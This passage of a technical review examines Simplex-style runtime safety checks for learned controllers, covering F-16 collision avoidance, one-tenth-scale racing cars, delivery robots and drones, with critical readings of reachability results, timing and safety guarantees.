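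The researchers compared these networks running alone with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart. A horizontal distance below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
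| 7 | 70,000 ft | 277 ft | At least 1,500 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks forced wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their direct routes. With seven, the researchers also tried required distances of 1,000 and 500 feet. This required changing only one number in the decision module, whereas the original system would have needed a new table and newly trained networks. The 15 aircraft circled the centre as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed this behaviour.

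These four scenarios have symmetrical starting positions and are not a statistical test. They are useful mainly because they show that the method can handle a plant with 240 state variables, far too many for the grids and offline computations of earlier Simplex designs.

### Where the safety theorem can fail

The theorem requires a permanently safe plan at the start. This was easy to provide in the case studies, where the robots could remain at rest and the aircraft could fly in clockwise circles forever. Finding one such plan is much easier than verifying a controller for every state the plant might enter, but a system that starts up during an emergency may not have one. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) guarantees safety for all future time only under the same condition.

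The plan also has to end in a condition the plant can maintain, such as standing still for a car. For the aircraft, the module required the plan to end with every aircraft nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. Once two aircraft flying straight at constant speed are moving apart, they will keep moving apart.

The corresponding test for the robots, as Sheikhi and colleagues describe it, is not quite strict enough. It requires only that the robots' straight-line paths do not cross after the plan ends. Suppose one robot is moving east at 0.1 units per second, and another, 3 units to its north and half a unit to its west, is heading south at 2 units per second. Their paths never cross, but the second robot passes about 0.65 units behind the first, when the minimum allowed separation is 1.7. A module that accepted such a plan would not be correct in the theorem's sense.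 The reported runs show no such violation, and calculating the smallest future distance between each pair of robots would fix the test. The decision module therefore needs careful verification, even though the controllers need none.

An inaccurate plant model can undermine every check. For the F-16s, the module simulated each plan once, without wind or sensor errors. The closest pair of the 15 aircraft stayed only half a foot outside the 1,500-foot limit, so a small model error could have brought them inside it, though still far from a collision. When the model includes uncertainty, the module has to compute reachable sets. The researchers did this for the seven robots, first with errors in measured positions and speeds and then with small disturbances at every step.

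The reachable sets grow over the course of the plan because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands and does not react to new measurements. If disturbances keep changing the robots' speeds, no fixed list can keep coasting robots apart forever, so the plan needs to end with a controller that reacts, such as an autopilot that holds an aircraft on its circle. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest ending the plan in a region where a simple stable controller provably keeps the plant, much as the 2014 method relied on the ellipsoid. Engineers would still have to verify that controller, but only for a small region.

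### When a check takes too long

If a check does not finish in time, the decision module abandons it and sends the next command from the stored plan, which it has already checked. It also uses the stored plan if a controller gets stuck in a loop and proposes nothing. Sheikhi and colleagues recommend separate hardware, as in Bak's 2009 design, to prevent a faulty controller from crashing the decision module as well.

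In the earlier example, the car brakes for a single period if one check is late. If every check is late, the car brakes to a standstill and stays there. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore consider the architecture unsuitable for systems in which checks often don't finish in time.

Computing the reachable sets for the seven robots took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the 300-millisecond control period. The F-16s need more computation. Each aircraft's simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take one processor about 16 seconds, eight times their control period. Fifteen processors working in parallel could check it in just over a second, leaving less than a second for the fallback controller to build the plan.

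## Tests on one-tenth-scale cars, 2022

Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated robots and F-16s. In 2022, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues ran an online reachability check on a physical car while learned controllers steered it. They described the work in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. The five researchers worked at Vanderbilt University, and one, Taylor Johnson, was a co-author of the 2014 method. They kept that method's face-lifting program but replaced its switching rule with a simpler one, which the 2014 safety proof does not cover.

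### The car and its model

F1TENTH is an open-source design for a one-tenth-scale racing car. It starts with a radio-controlled car and adds a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), a stereo camera, motion sensors and a small Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer. A simulator models the same car and sensors. Race laps are usually 30 to 50 metres long, but a lap of the laboratory track was only about 13 metres, so the team limited the car to 1.5 metres per second.

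The check predicts the car's motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores skidding:

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = (v/L) tan δ,  v′ = c(s − v)

Here x and y give the car's position, θ its heading and v its speed. The steering angle is δ, and L is the distance between the axles, 0.45 metres. The throttle sets a target speed s, and the constant c determines how quickly the car approaches it. The team used recorded drives to estimate c and two constants that relate the throttle to s, with separate estimates for the simulated and the real car because they behave differently. After a change of throttle, the model of the real car closes 63 per cent of the gap to its new target speed in 0.34 seconds, and the model of the simulated car does so in 0.51 seconds.

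In validation drives, the mean squared error was 0.003 for the simulated car and 0.000675 for the real one. These averages suggest a good fit at low speed, but a safety proof requires a bound on the largest possible error, which an average does not provide.

### Four learned controllers and a gap follower

The learned controllers only steered, while a separate routine held the speed constant. The team compared four of them:

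- The camera network turns images into steering angles. Other researchers had designed it for a full-sized car, and it has about 1.6 million weights.
- The lidar network receives nine distances, measured in different directions, and has fewer than 5,000 weights.
- The soft actor-critic (SAC) network has the same structure as the lidar network but learned by reinforcement learning.
- The augmented random search (ARS) controller also learned by reinforcement learning. It is not a neural network and simply multiplies 271 lidar distances by one set of weights.

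The camera and lidar networks learned by imitating a conventional controller that follows the middle of an empty track. The two reinforcement learners received a reward for progress around the track, which at a fixed speed they could increase by cutting corners. All four were trained for a speed of 1 metre per second, with no obstacles on the track.

The fallback controller was a gap follower, which finds the widest opening around the car and steers towards the middle of it. This program had won an F1TENTH competition in April 2019. Musau and colleagues chose it because it was simple and good at avoiding collisions. They did not try to verify it, since they were mainly interested in reachability as a switching rule.

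### Checking a command that never changes

The decision module works through the following steps 20 times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a steering angle.
2. The module computes a chain of boxes that contains every position the car could reach during the next second if the steering and throttle stayed fixed. It enlarges each box to allow for the size of the car.
3. It compares each box with the walls, which it stores as closely spaced points, and with a box around each cone on the track. If it finds an overlap, it abandons the pass and starts again with time steps half as long.
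4. It goes on refining the boxes until its computing budget, normally 25 milliseconds, is nearly used up or the steps reach a minimum length.
5. If the last pass found no overlap, the proposed angle is acceptable. Otherwise, the gap follower takes over.

After an override, the learned controller keeps proposing angles and regains control once it has proposed safe ones for 25 periods, or 1.25 seconds.

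The first pass uses ten steps of 0.1 seconds. On the computer that ran the simulations, the program typically completed about five passes in 25 milliseconds, so the last one had 160 steps. To avoid acting on a half-finished pass, the program assumes before each one that it will take twice as long as the last, adds a margin, and stops if too little time remains.

Assuming that the command stays fixed for a second is crude, because the controller updates the steering every 0.05 seconds. If it turns the wheels by 10 degrees to make a small correction, holding that angle for a second would, according to the bicycle model, carry the car 0.05 metres sideways at 0.5 metres per second, 0.19 metres at 1 and 0.43 metres at 1.5. This sideways distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a harmless correction can be mistaken for a turn into the wall, especially at higher speeds.

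The waiting time multiplies the effect of each false alarm. If the module rejected a random one in 50 commands, the learned controller would be in charge only about 60 per cent of the time.

A less conservative check would predict how the controller steers as the car moves. To do that, the module would need to predict what the sensors would measure at each future position. This is difficult for a lidar and harder for the camera network, because the module would have to generate the images the camera would capture. Musau and colleagues left this check for future work.

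### 1,440 simulated runs

The simulations covered four controllers, three speeds, two computing budgets (10 and 25 milliseconds), and tracks with and without six randomly placed cones. The module had the cones' positions in advance. Each of the 48 combinations had 30 runs of up to a minute. The table gives the average share of time the learned controller was in charge.

| Learned controller | Cones on track | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
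|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | No | 94% | 79% | 53% |
| Camera network | Yes | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Lidar network | No | 99% | 95% | 44% |
| Lidar network | Yes | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| SAC network | No | 50% | 11% | 9% |
| SAC network | Yes | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| ARS controller | No | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| ARS controller | Yes | 67% | 46% | 27% |

Every learned controller was in control for a smaller share of the time as the speed rose. The lidar network's share fell the most, but the SAC network had the smallest share at every speed. Musau and colleagues attribute the SAC network's frequent overrides to aggressive cornering. Cones made little difference to its share, presumably because it already spent much of its time close to the walls.

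*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Musau's 2022 doctoral dissertation, reports the results separately for each computing budget. Raising the budget from 10 to 25 milliseconds allowed about one more pass, which should roughly halve the error caused by long time steps. But on the track without cones at 1 metre per second, the camera network's share of control rose only from 77 to 80 per cent, and the lidar network's stayed at about 95 per cent. Coarse boxes therefore probably caused few of the overrides. More likely causes are the fixed command and driving that really was too close to the walls.

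Collisions occurred in 93 of the 1,440 runs, or 6.5 per cent. Of these, 53 were among the 240 runs with the two imitation-learned controllers at 1.5 metres per second. The collision rate in those 240 runs was 22 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent in the rest.

Musau and colleagues describe the remaining 93.5 per cent as a success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour. But the paper gives no collision rate for the same controllers without the safeguard, so it doesn't show how many collisions the safeguard prevented. When the SAC network was tested at the higher speeds, the gap follower did nearly all the driving.

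### From the simulator to the laboratory

The team then made 80 runs with the real car, five for each combination of controller, speed and computing budget. They used no cones because the track was too cramped. The car drove at 0.5 or 1 metre per second and never hit anything. The learned controllers drove the car for only 9 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the combination. The next table compares this share with the simulator's, for tracks without cones and a budget of 25 milliseconds.

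| Learned controller | Simulator, 0.5 m/s | Real car, 0.5 m/s | Simulator, 1.0 m/s | Real car, 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 94% | 12% | 80% | 10% |
| Lidar network | 100% | 24% | 95% | 14% |
| SAC network | 50% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| ARS controller | 69% | 21% | 50% | 24% |

Musau and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the size of the track. The simulated track was at least 2 metres wide everywhere, while most of the real one was less than 1 metre wide. Along most of the real track, a car in the middle had less than half a metre between its centre and either wall, so holding one steering angle for a second would often take it into a wall.

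The controllers also faced conditions they had not met in training. According to Musau's dissertation, the simulated walls were smooth, but the team built the real ones from flexible ducting with ridges and occasional gaps. The experiments do not separate the effect of the narrow track from that of weaker driving. A run on a wider real track, or on a simulated copy of the narrow one, could have separated them.

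The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true collision rate were about 3.7 per cent per run, there would still be a one-in-20 chance of seeing none in 80 runs. The real car never drove at 1.5 metres per second, the speed at which most of the simulated collisions happened. The gap follower drove for at least three-quarters of the time on average, so the result is mainly evidence about how well it drives at low speed on an empty track.

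### Why a sound check did not prevent every collision

If the model is accurate, the boxes contain every position the car can reach while the command stays fixed. The command changes once the gap follower takes over, and the module's proof does not cover where the gap follower will steer.

The 2014 rule avoided this problem by checking whether the fallback controller could recover the plant, so the proof from the previous period still applied when a check failed. Bak and colleagues also required a verified fallback controller and verified switching logic, and the Vanderbilt cars had neither. When a check failed on the cars, the gap follower took over from a state that nobody had shown to be recoverable.

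Suppose a car that can brake at 2 metres per second squared is driving straight at a wall. At 1 metre per second, it needs 0.25 metres to stop. A rule based on a braking fallback would let the learned controller continue at that speed until the wall was about 0.3 metres away, but the fixed-command rule intervenes at 1 metre. At 6 metres per second, the car needs 9 metres to stop, but the fixed-command rule doesn't intervene until the wall is 6 metres away. In this example, the fixed-command rule intervenes earlier than necessary below about 4 metres per second and too late above it.

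The team chose the one-second horizon partly by measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second. That horizon could have supported a guarantee if the fallback controller had braked while keeping the last approved steering angle. In the bicycle model, the steering angle alone determines the curve the car follows, so the braking car would stay on the path covered by the last successful check. If it always stopped within 0.95 seconds, it would stop before the end of that path. The gap follower instead turns towards the widest opening, along a path that the module has not checked.

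In later simulations, Musau and colleagues lengthened the horizon and eliminated the 53 collisions that the imitation-learned controllers had at 1.5 metres per second. They attribute the need for a longer horizon to the difference in friction between the simulator and the laboratory. A longer horizon triggers the override sooner, which gives the gap follower more room. This helps in practice but does not prove that the gap follower can recover. Musau and colleagues state that the reachability algorithm has provable guarantees but the architecture does not, and that the car can enter a state in which a collision is inevitable.

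Model error weakens even the claim about the fixed command. The first set of experiments treated the fitted constants as exact, so a car that turned slightly more sharply than the model predicted could leave the computed boxes without any fault in the algorithm. The program can accept ranges instead of exact values, but someone has to establish those ranges first.

### Late checks

The program ran under ordinary Linux, which may pause any task to let another run. A real-time operating system can give the check priority and enforce its deadline. Without one, the team chose to fit in as many passes as possible and risk finishing late, rather than stop early with coarser boxes.

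On the Jetson, fewer than 2 per cent of checks exceeded their time budget for every combination. With a budget of 10 milliseconds, the worst average was 1.74 per cent, or about 21 late checks a minute. With 25 milliseconds, it was 0.07 per cent, or less than one a minute. Most late checks would still have finished within the 50-millisecond control period. For one combination, however, the longest check in each run averaged 31.6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 17.8. With only five runs, a spread this wide suggests that at least one check took longer than the control period.

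In the simulations, up to 4.7 per cent of checks were late with the 25-millisecond budget. Musau explains that one computer ran the simulator, the controllers and the check, so the operating system interrupted the check more often. For the real car, the team moved the learned controllers to a separate computer, partly because the camera network would have used too much of the Jetson's capacity. A car that had to run everything on board would probably miss more deadlines.

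The Jetson usually finished well before its 25-millisecond limit, taking about 10 milliseconds on average. On the narrow track, the program kept finding overlaps, so it abandoned each pass early and soon reached the minimum step length. Checks take less time when a car is more often in danger or appears to be, so the short average was not a sign of spare capacity.

All these timings are measurements, so a later run could exceed them. Lübke and Schupp had instead derived an upper limit on running time for their microcontroller. In a comparison of online tools, Musau credits the car's program with real-time guarantees, but these hold only if the computer always gives the program its share of processor time, which ordinary Linux does not guarantee.

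### Opponents that move

The extended study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, added other cars to the track. The module also computed a reachable set for each opponent and rejected a command if the car's own set overlapped any of them. The team made the fallback more cautious, limiting it to 0.3 metres per second and having it stop completely if anything came within half a metre. The main controller had to propose safe commands for 30 periods, or 1.5 seconds, before it regained control.

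The team tested three main controllers in simulation: the camera network, a conventional path tracker that follows the middle of the track, and the gap follower without its new speed limit. Two or three cars shared the track (the results tables count these as opponents), and the other cars drove at 0.5 metres per second. This time the team also ran every combination without the safeguard. Each combination had only five one-minute runs, but adding them up gives 60 runs per controller:

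| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no safeguard | Runs with a collision, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Path tracker | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The safeguard clearly helped the path tracker, which has no obstacle avoidance, and it prevented most of the camera network's collisions. According to the study's text, collisions also fell for the gap follower, but the tables show a rise from six to ten. All ten happened with two cars on the track and a set speed of 0.5 metres per second. In that setting, every run with the safeguard ended in a collision and no run without it did.

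The study does not explain this result. The faster opponent may have run into the guarded car from behind, since the fallback limited that car to 0.3 metres per second and sometimes stopped it. There were no collisions in the guarded runs with three cars, which suggests that particular features of the two-car set-up mattered more than the amount of traffic. The simulation files for *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* are public, so other researchers could investigate.

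The unguarded runs give a rough idea of how many warnings were unnecessary. With three cars, cones and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the gap follower drove for five minutes without a collision, yet the check labelled 35 per cent of its commands unsafe. The researchers attribute these warnings to the way it steers toward the largest opening, which often takes it close to walls and other cars.

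Lengthening the horizon again eliminated all collisions in further simulations, but the fallback then drove much more of the time. The study gives no figures for this trade-off in the races.

### A prediction is not a bound

The module computes an opponent's reachable set by assuming that the opponent keeps its current speed and direction. This is a prediction of the opponent's likely behavior, but a safety proof has to cover every move the opponent could make.

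An opponent might be able to steer as sharply as the team's own car, up to 34 degrees. If it steered that sharply at 0.5 metres per second, it would be about 0.18 metres to the side of its predicted position within a second. At 1.5 metres per second, it would be about 1.1 metres to the side, more than the width of most of the laboratory track. The module can use ranges to allow for sensor errors in the measured position and speed, but these ranges do not account for a decision to swerve.

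A true bound would include every manoeuvre the opponent's steering and motor allow. The set would fill much of a narrow track, so the module would reject almost any attempt to overtake. The researchers accepted the weaker assumption for short horizons and low speeds, and noted that an opponent that swerves abruptly can make a collision inevitable.

They also raced two physical cars but reported no collision counts for these races. The timing figures for the Jetson are identical to those of the camera network in the earlier single-car tests, so they don't show how much longer the check takes when it has to follow a second car.

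### The price of admitting uncertainty

In another 6,000-plus one-minute simulations, the researchers replaced the exact constants in the car's model with ranges. They measured how much this enlarged the reachable set and how long the camera network controlled the car.

They did this first with the car's exact position, taken from the simulator, and then with a particle filter, which estimates position from sensor data by keeping many guesses, called particles, about where the car is and which way it faces. The check covered all the particles rather than a single best estimate. In the table, the size of the set is the total area of its boxes, with overlaps counted more than once, so it is useful only for comparison.

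| Uncertainty in the constants | Network in charge, exact position | Size of set | Network in charge, particle filter | Size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.9 | 77% | 10.2 |
| 15% | 76% | 10.6 | 65% | 20.3 |
| 30% | 45% | 24.1 | 42% | 34.4 |
| 45% | 38% | 47.7 | 2% | 2,443 |

With an exact position, 15 per cent uncertainty reduced the network's driving time only slightly, even though the reachable set was more than three times as large. On a wide track, a somewhat larger set often still fits between the walls. At higher uncertainty, the network's driving time fell quickly. With the particle filter and 45 per cent uncertainty, the network hardly drove.

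These results show how much a given uncertainty in the car's constants reduces the network's time in control, but the study did not establish how uncertain the real car's constants are. If the uncertainty were 5 per cent, the safeguard could allow for it with almost no reduction. At 40 per cent, a safeguard that fully allowed for it would leave the network in control for between a sixth and a third of the time, even on the wide simulated track.

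Uncertainty about the opponents mattered less, because their enlarged reachable sets affected the check only when the cars were close together. The safeguard made this rare by waiting 1.5 seconds before returning control to the learned controller.

### Planning with reachable sets instead of guarding

Musau's dissertation also describes simulated races at much higher speeds, in which a planner used the reachable sets directly. The planner removed the walls, the obstacles and the opponents' predicted positions from the track, then searched for the best path through a convex part of what remained. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and this property makes the search easier. The system had no decision module or fallback controller.

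The races took place on three tracks, with opponents that mostly averaged between 3 and 6 metres per second. In each version of the planner, a simpler program, either a gap follower or a path tracker, chose the next target point. In the two-car races, the planner avoided a collision in 13 per cent of runs with its best combination of track and target program, and in no runs with four of the six combinations. With three cars, the best figure was 30 per cent. The ordinary path tracker, driving without the planner, avoided collisions in every two-car run on two of the tracks and in none on the third.

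Musau nevertheless considers the approach feasible, though with "varying degrees of efficacy". In four of the six two-car combinations, the planner's car averaged no more than 0.06 metres per second, and the race ended after about five and a half seconds. The planner's car had barely left the start, so the opponent probably ran into it. A car alone in a corridor can stay safe by standing still, but on a shared track that works only if the other cars avoid it.

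## Larger safe regions and checks on perception, 2023 to 2026

In the 2022 tests, the learned controllers steered the real car for at most 26 per cent of the time, and the check relied on the team's prepared map of the walls. Several groups have since reduced needless overrides, mainly by proving that fallback controllers can recover from more states. Others have examined what a safeguard can guarantee when a neural network, rather than a prepared map, has to locate the obstacles.

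### Storing proofs for the next lap

The 2014 decision module computes new reachable sets in every control period and then discards them, so a car on a circuit repeats nearly the same computation on every lap. In 2023, *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, by Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, proposed storing the results.

Their system starts with a small recoverable region that engineers prove offline. If the advanced controller's command would keep the plant inside this region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the decision module tries to extend the region:

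1. It takes the states that the command would lead to and widens them into a larger box, so that the result also covers nearby states.
2. It computes where the fallback controller would take the plant from this box, one control period at a time.
3. If a computed set touches an unsafe state, or if the module reaches a fixed number of periods without an answer, the attempt fails and the fallback controller takes over.
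4. If a computed set lies entirely within the known region and the sets computed earlier in the same attempt, the attempt succeeds. The module adds the new sets to the region, and the command goes ahead.

The usual induction still holds, because the fallback controller takes the plant from every added state to another state in the region. If the computer can't finish the proof in time, the fallback controller takes over for now. The module can complete the proof in the background and use it on the next visit.

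The method also handles requirements with deadlines. In one example, the water in two connected tanks must never rise above 0.8 metres, and if the level in the right-hand tank drops below 0.12 metres, it must reach 0.3 metres within 30 time units. The model includes a timer for this deadline, and any state in which the timer has run out counts as unsafe. When the advanced controller never added any water, the fallback controller took over only at the last moment when it could still meet the deadline.

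### Repairing the fallback controller

An extension sometimes fails because the fallback controller behaves badly in the new states. The 2025 version by Maderbacher and colleagues adds a procedure that repairs the controller.

One example of the repair uses a plant with a single variable, x, which must stay between −3 and 8. In each period x either rises by 2 or falls by 1. The fallback controller reverses a rise only while x is below 5, so if x is 6 and rising, it does nothing and x passes 8. The module therefore searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region. Two periods of falling take x from 6 to 4, which is already in the region. Once a reachability computation confirms the patch, the module adds it to the fallback controller. One more repair extends the region to the limit of 8.

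For a simulated racing car, each candidate patch turned the car to one heading, held it for a while, and then turned to a second heading. There were 12 choices for each heading and four for how long the car held the first, so the module had to try at most 576 patches.

The car drove on models of two Formula 1 circuits, Spielberg in Austria and Silverstone in Britain. Its original fallback controller steered to the middle of the track and stopped. Most of the proofs took place on the first lap. Later laps still needed about 40 each because the car never followed exactly the same line twice.

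A wider box in step 1 reduces the number of extensions but increases interventions by the fallback controller. Over 15,000 control periods, or seven and a half laps, the narrowest box led to 2,945 extensions and 123 interventions. A box four times as wide needed only 803 extensions, since each covered more states, but more attempts failed and interventions rose to 268, still only one per 56 control periods.

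On a desktop computer, the ordinary switching check took about 10 milliseconds and an extension took less than a second. Repairs took far longer, with ten simulated laps taking four hours on the Spielberg track and 18 hours on Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment.

The race-track results also depend on the simplifying assumption that the simulated car can change its speed instantly. Because the car has no stopping distance, its fallback controller can keep it safe from any point on the track by stopping. For a real car, the recoverable region would have to depend on speed, and the experiments do not show how long the proofs would then take.

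### Several fallback controllers for one robot

Many control periods are too short for an extension that takes up to a second. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, instead do the heavy computation offline and assemble the safe region on board. They worked with a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Their 2025 study used the same limit, and needless overrides there cancelled the benefit of the network.

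Whether such a robot can recover from a given state depends on the path ahead. For example, a robot to the left of its path has more trouble returning if the path bends right. A single region valid for every bend can contain only the states recoverable in all of them, so the team divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a separate region for each.

They first found an ellipse of states near the path within which the fallback controller is stable at every curvature. They then divided the remaining states into cells and computed 3.5 seconds of motion from each one using Taylor models, which enclose a reachable set with a polynomial and an error interval and are less prone to the wrapping effect than boxes. The program added a cell to the region if the robot stayed within the 1-metre limit and ended up inside the ellipse. Otherwise, it split the cell and tried again, up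 to a set number of times.

The onboard decision module estimates which curvatures the robot will meet during the longest possible recovery, and accepts only states from which the robot can recover for all of them. Only a few ranges of curvature matter on a gently curving stretch, so the region of accepted states is larger there. The offline work took about 100 minutes per fallback controller on a laptop.

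The robot also has two fallback controllers, a slow one with a larger region and a fast one with a smaller region. The team chose them after analysing 24 versions of a standard path tracker. A command may go ahead if either controller could recover the robot from the predicted state. After an override, the slow controller can begin the recovery and hand over to the fast one as soon as the robot enters the fast one's region. The network regains control when the robot is back inside the ellipse.

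In simulations that matched the model exactly, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. Using both fallback controllers gave the main controller only slightly more freedom than using one. The robot was on average 0.44 metres from the path when the override came, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slow controller and 0.39 metres with only the fast one.

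### A safety margin found by experiment

The model left out wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond. Because of these omissions, the real robot, with the same reversed steering, strayed more than 11 metres when the module predicted only one control period ahead, as the theory requires. The team therefore made the module predict further ahead, which triggers the override earlier. The table shows the largest deviation on three circular paths.

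| Prediction time | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Only the longest prediction, 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within 1 metre in every set-up. At half a second, each fallback controller was safe alone, but the combination was unsafe when the fast controller took over during a recovery. The offline analysis covers such handovers, but only for a robot that moves as the model predicts. No one has proved that 0.75 seconds is enough beyond these trials. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding slip, motor delay and acceleration limits to the offline analysis, which could replace tuning the prediction length by trial.

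The estimate of the path's curvature is another weak point. The module fits a circle to nearby waypoints. Using many waypoints filters out noise, but the module can then miss a sharp bend and accept an unrecoverable state. If it uses few, noise causes false alarms. The team used the larger number on the real robot.

They then let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot along an urban test route, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres. The fallback controllers intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting false alarms at the start and end of the route. In the 2025 version, every intervention had lasted at least 12.45 seconds. The new design interrupts a competent network much less, but three runs give little evidence of how well it would contain a bad one.

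The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds over 81,749 decisions, well within the 50-millisecond control period. But the robot has an Intel Core i7 processor, which is far more powerful than a typical microcontroller.

### Correcting a command instead of rejecting it

A Simplex architecture either accepts the advanced controller's command or replaces it. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible, just enough to keep the plant safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. The filter allows only commands for which

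h′ ≥ −γh

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Far from the boundary, h may shrink quickly. At the boundary it may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

For the car approaching a wall, h can be the distance left over after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2a),  h′ = −v(1 + u/a)

If the car is travelling at 4 metres per second, a is 4 metres per second squared and γ is 2 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 2d − 8. The table compares such a filter with the one-period Simplex rule from the first section, for a network that always commands full acceleration.

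| Distance to the wall at 4 m/s | Safety filter | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | Full acceleration | Full acceleration |
| 4 m | Coasting | Full acceleration |
| 3 m | Half braking | Full acceleration |
| 2.4 m | 80% braking | Full braking |

The filter interferes earlier than Simplex but more gently. A larger γ would make it act later and more sharply. Supporters of filters object that Simplex discards a whole command when a small correction would be enough. But in this example, a network that would have braked hard at 2.5 metres would lose more time under the filter than under Simplex.

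Jäger and colleagues describe several drawbacks of filters. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, finding the nearest permitted command is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. Otherwise the problem is harder, and engineers struggle to guarantee that the computer will solve it in time. A valid barrier function is also difficult to find for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators. If an engineer assumed that the car's brakes were twice as strong as they are, the filter would let the car get within 1 metre of the wall at 4 metres per second and then command braking that the car could not deliver. Small fluctuations near the boundary can also switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

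The last problem also occurs outside filters. In the water-tank study, an advanced controller that kept adding water alternated rapidly with the fallback controller when the tanks were nearly full.

The two approaches overlap, because a filter can also rely on a backup controller. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, by Llanes, Abate and Coogan, computes the reachable set under a backup controller at every step and applies the method to two drones that must not collide. A third approach blends the learned controller's commands with the backup controller's, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. Blending makes the handover smooth but is hard to prove safe. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command may steer straight into it.

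### Predicting how a network will react

The check on the 2022 cars assumed that the steering would stay fixed for one second. In *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (2025), Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues, again including Taylor Johnson, replaced this assumption with a prediction of what the network will do. Their software, RusTReach, is a Rust-language version of the face-lifting program.

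They applied it to vehicles that combine a conventional route planner with a learned policy. The planner produces a chain of waypoints around the known obstacles. The policy is a small neural network that steers the vehicle towards any nearby point it receives as a goal. It learned to do this in an empty space, so it has no ability to avoid obstacles. The safeguard keeps the vehicle safe by choosing the goals. Every 0.1 seconds, it does the following:

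1. It places five candidate goals along the line between the last waypoint and the next.
2. Starting with the candidate closest to the next waypoint, it computes a reachable set for the next second, with the policy steering towards that goal.
3. It gives the policy the first goal whose reachable set touches no obstacle.

In step 2, the program feeds the centre of each box to the network and uses the resulting command to compute the next box. This is possible because the network's inputs are the vehicle's state and goal, not camera images.

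The vehicles, a quadcopter and an F1TENTH car, were simulated, but the software ran on a small Nvidia Jetson Nano computer. The neighbourhood course was a large map, and the corridor course had a narrow gap between obstacles. The table compares this prediction with the older fixed-command version over 1,000 runs in each setting. A failure is a collision, a timeout or a moment when no candidate goal passes the check.

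| Vehicle and course | Obstacles | Failures, fixed command | Failures, predicted commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, neighbourhood | Static | 0.1% | 0% |
| Quadcopter, neighbourhood | Moving | 14.9% | 6.6% |
| Quadcopter, corridor | Static | 53.9% | 11.8% |
| Quadcopter, corridor | Moving | 98.8% | 18.3% |
| Car, neighbourhood | Static | 2.0% | 0% |
| Car, neighbourhood | Moving | 21.5% | 4.3% |
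| Car, corridor | Static | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| Car, corridor | Moving | 48.3% | 5.6% |

Predicting the commands helped in every setting, and often most in the corridor. This supports the suspicion that the fixed command caused many of the overrides on the narrow laboratory track in 2022. The quadcopter also crossed the neighbourhood with static obstacles in 18 seconds on average, compared with 30.5 seconds under a competing safeguard that encloses the reachable states in a circle. Choosing a goal took 8 to 40 milliseconds on average, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of the choices missed the 100-millisecond deadline.

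The method gains accuracy but no longer guarantees that the computed set includes every state the vehicle could reach, because the network's command at a corner of a box may be quite different from its command at the centre. Potteiger and colleagues used only the command at the centre because bounding the network's output over the whole box would take too long. The method also has no fallback controller. If all five goals fail the check, the program reports that something else must take over.

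### Obstacles that a network misses

All the guarantees described so far assume that the decision module receives the correct state and a complete list of obstacles. If a car's neural network fails to detect a stopped lorry, even a perfect reachability computation will find no overlap with it.

Perception Simplex, which Ayoosh Bansal, Lui Sha and others published in 2024, applies the Simplex idea to obstacle detection. A learned system drives the car, and a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm, which groups laser measurements by their geometry. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends the design.

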